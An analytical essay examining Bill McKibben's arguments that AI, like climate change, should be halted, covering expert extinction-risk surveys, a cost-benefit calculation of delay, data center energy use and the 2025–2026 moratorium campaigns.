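The protein example is less of a problem for McKibben than he assumed. DeepMind's program, AlphaFold, only predicts molecular structures, so a halt to general-purpose systems would not affect it. Some of the benefits he was prepared to give up may not require dangerous AI. He was also right about solar power. The price of a panel fell by 90 percent in the decade before 2019, but the UN climate talks in Antalya still collapsed in November 2026 without an agreed text, as he reported in *Switch to the Sun* (2026). Better engineering would not have created the missing political will. His precedents are weaker. He says people have "reined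 in" nuclear weapons, but nine countries have them today, though none has used them in war since 1945.

### What the survey asked

McKibben also wrote that ten percent of the people inventing these systems think the systems might wipe out the human species. He credited Klein, who had cited a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, but the survey found something different.

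For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied. One randomly chosen group estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was 10 percent. McKibben turned this estimate of the size of the risk into the share of researchers who saw any risk. That share was much larger. When AI Impacts asked about the long-run effects of AI in general, 48 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an "extremely bad" result such as extinction, while 25 percent gave it no chance.

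The 10 percent figure is not very reliable either. Another group gave a median of only 5 percent for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind, even though that chance cannot be smaller than the chance from loss of control alone. AI Impacts suggests that the difference may be noise, or that a more specific story sounds more likely.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2023 and got 2,778 responses, which Grace and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. On the broad question the median was again 5 percent, but the mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very high numbers. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that such speculation distracts from the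 harm AI already does through discrimination and loss of privacy. AI Impacts has defended its method in a *FAQ* (2025) on the grounds that all three wordings of the extinction question produced medians of 5 or 10 percent. That shows the answers don't depend much on the wording, but not that the respondents are good at forecasting. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), many highly skilled AI experts know little about basic AI safety ideas.

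*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the newest comparable forecasts, from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute questioned in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 2 percent chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow up to 2030, and a 10 percent chance if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, which is already hard to reconcile with what it did in mathematics that autumn. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a further survey in November, in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development.

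### Is delay "mathematically sound"?

McKibben admits that some people would die waiting for a drug that AI could have found sooner. He answers that "erring on the side of avoiding extinction seems mathematically sound", but he gives no calculation to support this.

If AI would lead to medicines that save 2 million lives a year, a delay that postponed them by ten years would result in 20 million more deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so cutting its probability by one percentage point, say from 5 percent to 4, would save 80 million lives on average. These inputs are invented, apart from the population, but the same calculation works with other numbers. A delay saves more lives than are lost if it reduces the probability of extinction by more than the years of delay times the lives the medicines would save per year, divided by 8 billion. In this example, that threshold is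 0.25 percentage points.

McKibben speaks of waiting "a generation or two". A thirty-year delay would mean 60 million more deaths and would have to cut the risk by 0.75 percentage points to make up for them. A sixty-year delay would have to cut it by 1.5 points. The quality of the medicines matters even more than the length of the delay. About 60 million people die every year, and Kurzweil expects AI to save most of them. If it saved 20 million a year, a thirty-year delay would have to cut the risk by 7.5 points, which is more than the entire risk of 5 percent in the median answer.

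All of this assumes that waiting makes AI safer. The table shows a ten-year delay when it does and when it doesn't.

| What happens | Extinction risk | Lives saved by lower risk | Lives lost to later medicines | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers use the time to make AI safer | 5% → 4% | 80 million | 20 million | 60 million |
| The same danger arrives ten years later | 5% → 5% | 0 | 20 million | −20 million |
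| Careful developers stop and a careless rival goes ahead | 5% → 6% | −80 million | 0 | −80 million |
| Researchers make AI safer, but the medicines would have saved 20 million a year | 5% → 4% | 80 million | 200 million | −120 million |

In the third row, nobody loses any medicines, because the rival's AI produces them on time. If a delay can only end in the first or third row, it is worth attempting only if it has at least a 57 percent chance of holding.

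There is some evidence that slower progress is safer. Optimists and pessimists on the Forecasting Research panel agreed that fast progress raises the risk, because governments and society have less time to adapt. The risk differs by 8 percentage points between their fast and slow scenarios, and since the catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people, that comes to at least 64 million lives on average. However, nobody in the slow scenario chose to stop. AI might progress slowly because it is hard to build, which is little evidence about the effects of a delay that some developers accept and others evade. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, treats the decision to have AI systems start designing their own successors as a game between two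 parties who face the same choice, and he argues that there is no clear framework for predicting the outcome. This is the same kind of race as the one among parents, but between AI companies or countries.

The table counts only people who are alive now, whereas McKibben wants the human game to continue. If everyone who might be born later is also counted, extinction is so much worse that almost any real reduction in risk would justify a long wait. But counting them does not improve the second row, where the risk stays the same, and it makes the third row worse.

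### Wild nature and human meaning

McKibben compared the two dangers most fully in *A human environmentalism*, published on October 6, 2026. In *The End of Nature* he had mourned the loss of nature's independence, which he thought gave nature its meaning. He now says that the main reason to fight warming is the havoc it causes, but that the loss of anything truly wild "accounts for a sadness beneath the fear". He sees AI the same way. He says it pollutes, threatens jobs and might kill billions of people, and that any of these would be reason enough to shut it down. Beneath those fears is his sadness that AI removes the limits people have always struggled against and defined themselves by. In 2019 he had worried more about the loss of meaning than about runaway machines, but by 2026 he considered the physical danger enough reason to stop AI.

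McKibben deliberately picks a trivial example. Chatbots had begun producing imitation New Yorker cartoons signed with the names of real cartoonists. Jason Adam Katzenstein, who draws for the magazine, saw this as an attempt to make cartoonists obsolete because they "cost money and take time". McKibben, who knew many of the cartoonists from his years at the magazine, agrees, but he minds more that something else has taken over a small, delightful corner of human life. He objects similarly to software that keeps offering to write his letters, because although it would produce more of them, "the point is the doing."

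His other example is mathematics. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, mathematics' best-known prize, protested against AI companies' use of famous mathematical problems as a benchmark. They wrote that years of training used to produce understanding and new questions along with the answer, and that AI now produces only the answer. *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (Thompson, 2026) quotes the medalist Hugo Duminil-Copin, who cried after OpenAI released a batch of proofs that October: "They have annihilated my field of research."

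Cartoons are a fairly weak parallel with wild nature. A cartoonist can still draw even if fewer magazines pay for it, whereas nobody can step outside a changed climate. Chess, which McKibben named in 2023 as something people lose themselves in, has flourished since a computer beat the world champion in 1997. Mathematics fits his comparison much better, because only one person can be the first to prove a theorem. Each famous problem that a machine solves is gone for the people who had hoped to solve it, much as a logged forest is gone for hikers. The mathematician Steven Strogatz told Thompson that colleagues were accusing the companies of "strip-mining our subject", but also that he felt exhilarated on some days. In *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (2026), Kasirzadeh calls AI a transformative chapter in the history of mathematics but not the final one.

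Common Dreams reprinted the essay as *We Need a Human Environmentalism to Fight AI's Assault on Meaning* (2026). The summary calls for a movement and says that technology must somehow serve humanity, or else people must contain it, "if that is still possible".

### How far the likeness goes

McKibben told Heim in 2019 that questions about AI felt like questions about climate had thirty years before, when people could see the trouble coming but had not begun to discuss it. In both cases, he also sees a few companies making decisions for everyone, and he expects delay to make the problem harder because a technology gains defenders as it makes money. He calls climate change "a timed test" because he thinks that if people don't solve it soon, they never will.

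Exxon's scientists understood global warming by the late 1970s, and the company then paid to spread doubt about it. AI companies, by contrast, employ people who say in public that their product might kill everyone, and in September 2026 industry leaders expressed support for slowing down.

The evidence differs as well. When McKibben spoke to The Intercept in 2019, scientists had measured more than a degree of warming and oceans 30 percent more acidic, and they understood the physics that connected both to carbon dioxide. The case that AI will escape control rests on arguments and on early signs in existing systems, and experts' estimates run from zero to near certainty. Estimates also vary between groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the audience at a Harvard event answered a version of the AI Impacts question, the median answer was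 between 40 and 60 percent, roughly ten times what AI researchers had given.

Climate campaigners can also offer a substitute for coal, since a country can get its electricity from other sources. McKibben's alternative to advanced AI is what he calls regular old intelligence, which is slower. He thinks that is no loss, but people who want cures sooner will disagree.

Restraint on AI also depends far more on everyone taking part than cutting emissions does, a difference McKibben doesn't discuss. Every ton of carbon dioxide kept out of the air prevents a little warming, even if other countries keep burning coal, whereas one AI company that stops may prevent nothing if its rivals build the same system.

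### Which threat is larger?

McKibben still ranks climate change above AI as a threat. In *A human environmentalism* he calls the greenhouse effect "by far the biggest threat" that the world he was born into has faced, counting other creatures as well as people. On that measure he has a good case, because warming is already destroying habitats and killing people, and AI has done nothing on that scale. In *Hold my (warm) beer* (2026), written during that September's alarm over AI, he predicted that nature would keep climate in the news. The El Niño then building in the Pacific, a natural ocean warming that raises global temperatures, had already matched the daily record from 2015.

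The ranking looks much weaker as a forecast of catastrophe. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 from climate change (a figure repeated in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity*, 2024) and 1 in 10 from AI. These are one man's judgments, but the median expert on the Forecasting Research panel also attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30 percent if it is slow.

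The two dangers are closer when measured by expected deaths. A 10 percent chance of losing at least 800 million people comes to at least 80 million expected deaths. The economist Daniel Bressler estimated in 2021 that a path to about 4 degrees of warming would cause 83 million extra deaths by 2100 from the effects of temperature alone. The AI figure is a minimum, and it depends on a forecast that nobody can check. The climate figure leaves out floods, famine and war, but it is based on more warming than many scientists now expect.

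McKibben's reason for putting climate first, that it could make everything else moot, has become harder to use because AI might do the same. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10 percent, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). McKibben quoted the warning in *The Two Horsemen, Riding in Formation* (2026), which gives the researcher's time frame as the next decade. The safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. McKibben now accepts that the chance is "non-trivial". By his reasoning, AI has at least as strong a claim to attention as warming, unless he thinks the danger is much smaller than the researchers he quotes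 do.

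## What does McKibben want done about AI now, and how does it differ from other calls to stop?

McKibben is campaigning for a moratorium on new data centers, the warehouse-sized buildings full of computer chips where companies train and run their AI systems. This is a narrower demand than an end to AI. He arrived at it over two and a half years of newsletter essays, in which his view of AI's abilities changed much more than his view of how to respond.

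### Four essays on data centers

In a March 2024 essay reprinted by ZNetwork, McKibben argued that clean power could not keep up with AI. He thought building enough solar and wind for existing homes and electric cars would already stretch what was technically and politically possible, so in a rational world "we would put off scaling AI for now". He added that people needed the wisdom to say no to some things, "at least until the emergency subsides". He was calling for a postponement, rather than the relinquishment he had asked for in *Enough*.

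McKibben's most alarming number was probably a mistake. He quoted a Bloomberg report that the head of the utility NextEra expected American power demand to rise by 81 percent in five years. A few months earlier, the consultancy Grid Strategies had reported that grid planners had raised their forecast of five-year growth from 2.6 percent to 4.7 percent. That is an 81 percent increase in the forecast, which someone seems to have mistaken for an increase in demand. Demand grew by about 2 percent in 2024.

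By October 2025 people were asking McKibben what use clean energy was if AI would use it all. In *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?*, he answered that nobody knew how much power AI would need. He cited the energy analyst Amory Lovins, who recalled that in 1999 the coal industry had claimed information technology would need half the nation's electricity by 2020. Investors lost money on hundreds of unneeded power plants. Lovins also expected chips to keep getting more efficient. If the country did need enormous data centers, McKibben thought solar power was the obvious way to run them, but the Trump administration had just cancelled a 6.2-gigawatt solar project in Nevada.

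McKibben backed a moratorium in late February 2026. In *My native intelligence considers AI data centers*, he still thought much of the demand was speculative, because developers often apply in several places for one project. By one estimate, they had asked for five to ten times as many grid connections as they would ever use. But developers were building plenty of data centers, and those who couldn't wait for the grid were installing their own gas turbines. He wrote that "we should pause before remaking society", and that if society later decided it wanted the technology, each developer should have to follow a rule he called BEYONCE, for "Bring Your Own New Clean Energy".

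The fourth essay, *The Two Horsemen*, came out on September 15, 2026, days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI was getting out of control. McKibben wrote that American data centers were about to become "a giant new fossil-fuel burning country", and he drafted a speech for any Democrat considering a 2028 presidential run. In it, the candidate concedes that elections are usually decided by the price of groceries and rent, then says that some of the world's richest people have forced AI on a public that never asked for it. McKibben thought most Democrats were "playing small ball". Common Dreams reprinted the essay under a title that made his purpose plainer, *It's Time for the Democrats to Run Against the AI Apocalypse* (2026).

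### How much electricity and gas?

In October 2025 McKibben put data centers' share of American electricity at roughly 4.4 percent. This matches Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's estimate for 2023, so it was correct but slightly out of date. In Scientific American's *AI's Power Needs Will Destroy the Renewable Energy Revolution*, the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt puts data centers' consumption at 183 terawatt-hours in 2024, with growth of 16 percent in 2025. That comes to about 212 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 5 percent of the national total.

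The laboratory's forecast for 2028 is 325 to 580 terawatt-hours. Data centers would reach the low end by growing at about the 2025 rate, while the high end would require growth of 40 percent a year. McKibben was right that the forecasts were uncertain, but even the lowest one is a large increase.

Campaigners sometimes use much bigger numbers. 350.org's *Tell Congress* (2026), a letter for supporters to send to their senators, says data center demand will grow from 80 to 150 gigawatts by 2028. A constant 80 gigawatts would come to 700 terawatt-hours a year, more than three times the 2025 figure, so the letter's numbers must be closer to maximum capacity than to average use.

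The gas figure in *The Two Horsemen* comes from the research company BloombergNEF, which expected data centers to burn an extra 15 billion cubic feet a day by 2035, after allowing for projects that are never finished. Only four countries, including the United States, burn more than that now. That much gas would generate about 570 to 810 terawatt-hours a year, depending on turbine efficiency, and release about 300 million tons of carbon dioxide, roughly what Britain emits, not counting methane leaks. So McKibben's comparison with a country is fair. However, BloombergNEF had forecast only 6.9 billion cubic feet the previous December. Its estimate more than doubled in nine months, so it should not be relied on too heavily.

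Some of McKibben's allies think he is giving data centers too much attention. In *Hold my (warm) beer*, McKibben quotes Aniket Shah, an energy strategist at the bank Jefferies, who said that the real task is cutting 50 billion tons of greenhouse gases to zero and that growth in data centers is not among the top five causes. Al Gore pointed out that uncovered landfills emit far more than data centers.

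They are right about the present. The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, according to harmoniousdiscourse's *The Compute Rebellion*. At the average emissions rate of the world's power plants, generating that electricity would produce less than 0.4 percent of Shah's 50 billion tons. The gas BloombergNEF expects would add another 0.6 percent.

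McKibben concedes the point about the global total and answers with local examples. In Oregon, data centers accounted for about 23 percent of retail electricity sales in 2025. In Tennessee, Reuters found that Elon Musk's company xAI had installed 59 gas turbines without federal clean air permits, near mostly Black neighborhoods with high rates of lung disease. He also cites a study in which two former Microsoft employees estimated that oil companies' use of AI to find and extract more oil and gas could cause 3.3 to 13.3 times as much climate pollution as powering the data centers. But that is mainly a reason to stop oil companies from using AI this way, since they could do it just as well with a solar-powered data center.

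### Could data centers pay for clean power?

In 2015, Hunt predicted that solar power would become cheaper than fossil fuels, and he thought McKibben's 2025 book on solar, *Here Comes the Sun*, confirmed it. But he complained that the book overlooks AI's demand for electricity, which might grow faster than anyone can deploy renewables. He is right about the book, but McKibben had made almost the same argument himself in March 2024. Hunt may also be too pessimistic. He calculates that data centers could use 15 to 20 percent of American electricity by 2030 if companies complete half of the giant projects they have announced, but at the 2025 growth rate the share would be about 10 percent.

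Data centers could also help get solar power built, because technology companies are rich, want power quickly, and can sign long contracts that let developers borrow money. McKibben himself reports that Google had signed up for two big solar farms in Texas, and the head of NextEra said in 2025 that solar and batteries could reach the grid in 12 to 18 months. New customers can also hold down other people's bills by sharing the fixed costs of the grid. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley and the consultancy Brattle found that states where demand grew between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases, although that may not continue where utilities have to build new plants for data centers.

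Whether this works depends on what is holding solar power back. If developers mainly lack customers, Google's money leads to solar farms that nobody would otherwise have built. If they mainly lack permits or grid connections, Google's solar farm displaces one that could have replaced a coal plant. The cancelled project in Nevada fits the second case, and so does the rush to gas. Researchers at the environmental group Urgewald tied about 37 percent of the gas plant capacity proposed over two years to data centers and AI. In *Welcome to the Plunderdome* (2026), McKibben accused Amazon and its peers of abandoning their climate pledges to get more computing power.

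His BEYONCE rule would deal with part of this problem by preventing new emissions. It wouldn't reduce existing ones, and it could still slow the replacement of coal if clean power is hard to build.

### Useless or too powerful?

In 2025 and early 2026 McKibben relied on two skeptics who thought AI was much less impressive than its makers claimed. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were a dead end and that nobody should trust them. Ed Zitron, a blogger who covers the industry's finances, argued that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic would never earn back what they had spent. McKibben did not claim to know whether they were right, but he wrote in October 2025 that AI would have to "do more than help kids cheat on their homework", and in February 2026 he presented Marcus as the best advocate of the view that the models might be near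 the limit of their abilities.

By October 2026 McKibben was writing that AI threatened the jobs many people depend on and might kill billions. He has not explained the change, and his writing still sometimes reflects the older view. On September 22, a week after taking the extinction warnings seriously in *The Two Horsemen*, he called AI "the hallucination machine".

AI progress in 2026 refuted the idea that the models were near their limit. Within months of the February essay, AI was solving famous math problems that had been open for decades. This also weakens the hope McKibben took from Lovins, because people will want much more AI that can do this kind of work.

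Zitron's financial argument is stronger, because a technology can work and still ruin its investors, as railways often did. Heatmap, a climate and energy news site, calculated that Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon invested over $560 billion in AI and data centers through 2024 and 2025 and reported only $35 billion in revenue from it. But those figures cover the years before the technology improved so much.

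McKibben can consistently oppose AI whether it is useless or powerful, because useless AI wastes electricity and powerful AI endangers people. But the two cases call for different policies. If AI is a bubble, campaigners mainly need to delay construction until investors lose interest. If it is as powerful as he now fears, investors' interest will keep growing, and delaying construction in one town or state won't be enough.

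### The moratorium campaign

McKibben's organization, Third Act, joined the opposition to data centers early. Its organizing director, Michael Richardson, was among those pushing for a moratorium in New York, and argued that the state should pause data centers instead of renewable energy. McKibben says that Third Act and GrayPAC, a linked political group, have joined local resistance "in place after place". They also held an event with Justin Pearson, a Tennessee state representative who helped start the campaign against Musk's data center in Memphis.

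The campaign spread quickly:

- **December 2025.** More than 200 groups called for a national moratorium, and towns or counties in at least fourteen states already had local ones. Senator Bernie Sanders suggested a halt to new construction in a television interview, as HeraldNet reported.
- **June 2026.** Engelfried (2026), in *The data center backlash that’s uniting America*, reported the passage of a statewide moratorium in New York.
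- **July 2026.** 350.org, which McKibben co-founded, asked its supporters to back a bill in Congress for a national moratorium.
- **August 2026.** Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, paused new grid approvals for data centers until the state completed an audit, according to Techstrong's *Follow the Lobby Money Part Three* (2026).

Yoder (2026), in *Climate activists take on a new foe*, describes a climate movement that has found new energy in these local fights while national climate policy has stalled. Cohen (2026), in *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers*, thinks the issue could bring rural and urban voters together. But Teirstein and Yoder (2026), in *America's data center backlash is bipartisan*, report that some experts wonder how long the backlash can stay bipartisan.

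People may join because they worry about their electric bill, their well or the noise, but McKibben thinks many also want to stand up to the billionaires behind AI. In an August 2026 essay that Resistance Media (2026) quotes, he calls the construction boom part of "the extension of oligarchic control over our lives". A Marquette Law School poll, reported by The Nation, gives his view some support. In March 2026, 69 percent of those surveyed in Wisconsin said the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits, and the same share said AI was developing too fast. But a company that paid its neighbors' electric bills and ran quietly on solar power could still win over a good part of this coalition.

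A local moratorium protects a town's air and water, but the developer may already have applied in four or five other places. A national one would do much more to limit gas burning, but it would be a weak way to stop AI, because companies could still put better chips in the buildings they already have. McKibben quoted an example from Lovins to show that AI might need less energy than people feared. By Nvidia's figures, its 2024 chips used 31 times less energy than its 2020 chips for the same work. If Congress had frozen data centers' electricity use in 2020, companies could still have done up to 31 times as much computing by replacing every chip.

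Companies could also build abroad. When the Trump administration said the United States must stay ahead of China, McKibben replied that Chinese models seem to use less energy and that China is building huge amounts of clean power. He answers the climate objection but doesn't address what happens if China develops more powerful AI while America waits.

### Other calls to stop

The best-known call for a pause is the March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. McKibben supported the letter in his newsletter. In October 2025 the institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. It isn't clear that McKibben signed either.

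In 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. Sanders's *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* combines the complaints about electricity and water with warnings of human extinction. McKibben has praised Sanders's call for a moratorium.

In September 2026, several AI industry leaders also supported some effort to slow research. McKibben welcomed this and noted that nothing like it had happened in forty years of fighting over the climate.

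| Proposal | What stops | For how long | Main reason | What would lift the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKibben's relinquishment, since 2003 | Germline engineering, advanced robotics and nanotechnology, and now advanced AI | Indefinitely | They take away human meaning even if they work | A change of mind about what people need |
| McKibben's data center moratorium, February 2026 | New data centers | Until society decides it wants them | Carbon emissions and the remaking of society | A public decision to build, with new clean power |
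| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Developers cannot predict or control their systems | Shared safety rules that outside experts oversee |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No fixed term | Extinction, loss of control, lost jobs and lost freedom | Broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and strong public support |
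| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, 2026 | New AI data centers | Until national safeguards exist | Safety, jobs, electric bills and the environment | Federal safeguards |
| AI industry statements, September 2026 | Nothing outright, but research would slow | Left open | Warnings that AI is getting out of control | Terms still to be agreed |

The biggest difference would appear if the safety work succeeded. If researchers proved that a superintelligent system would always do what people asked and never harm them, the 2023 letter would have served its purpose, and AI companies would have no safety reason to keep going slowly. The bill's backers would still want protection for workers and electricity customers, but Congress could provide that.

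McKibben would still object to AI that was proven safe. The proof would remove the danger of mass death, but a safe machine can take over meaningful work as easily as a dangerous one. It would probably take over more of it, because fewer people would be afraid to use it, and that would make the loss of meaning he worries about more likely.

The 2025 statement comes closest to allowing for this objection. It requires public support, so people could accept the proof that superintelligence was safe and still refuse it because they didn't want to live with it. McKibben's own data center proposal also leaves the decision to society. If the public had the debate he wanted and chose to go ahead, he would be asking only for clean power, which would not help the mathematicians and cartoonists he wrote about that October.
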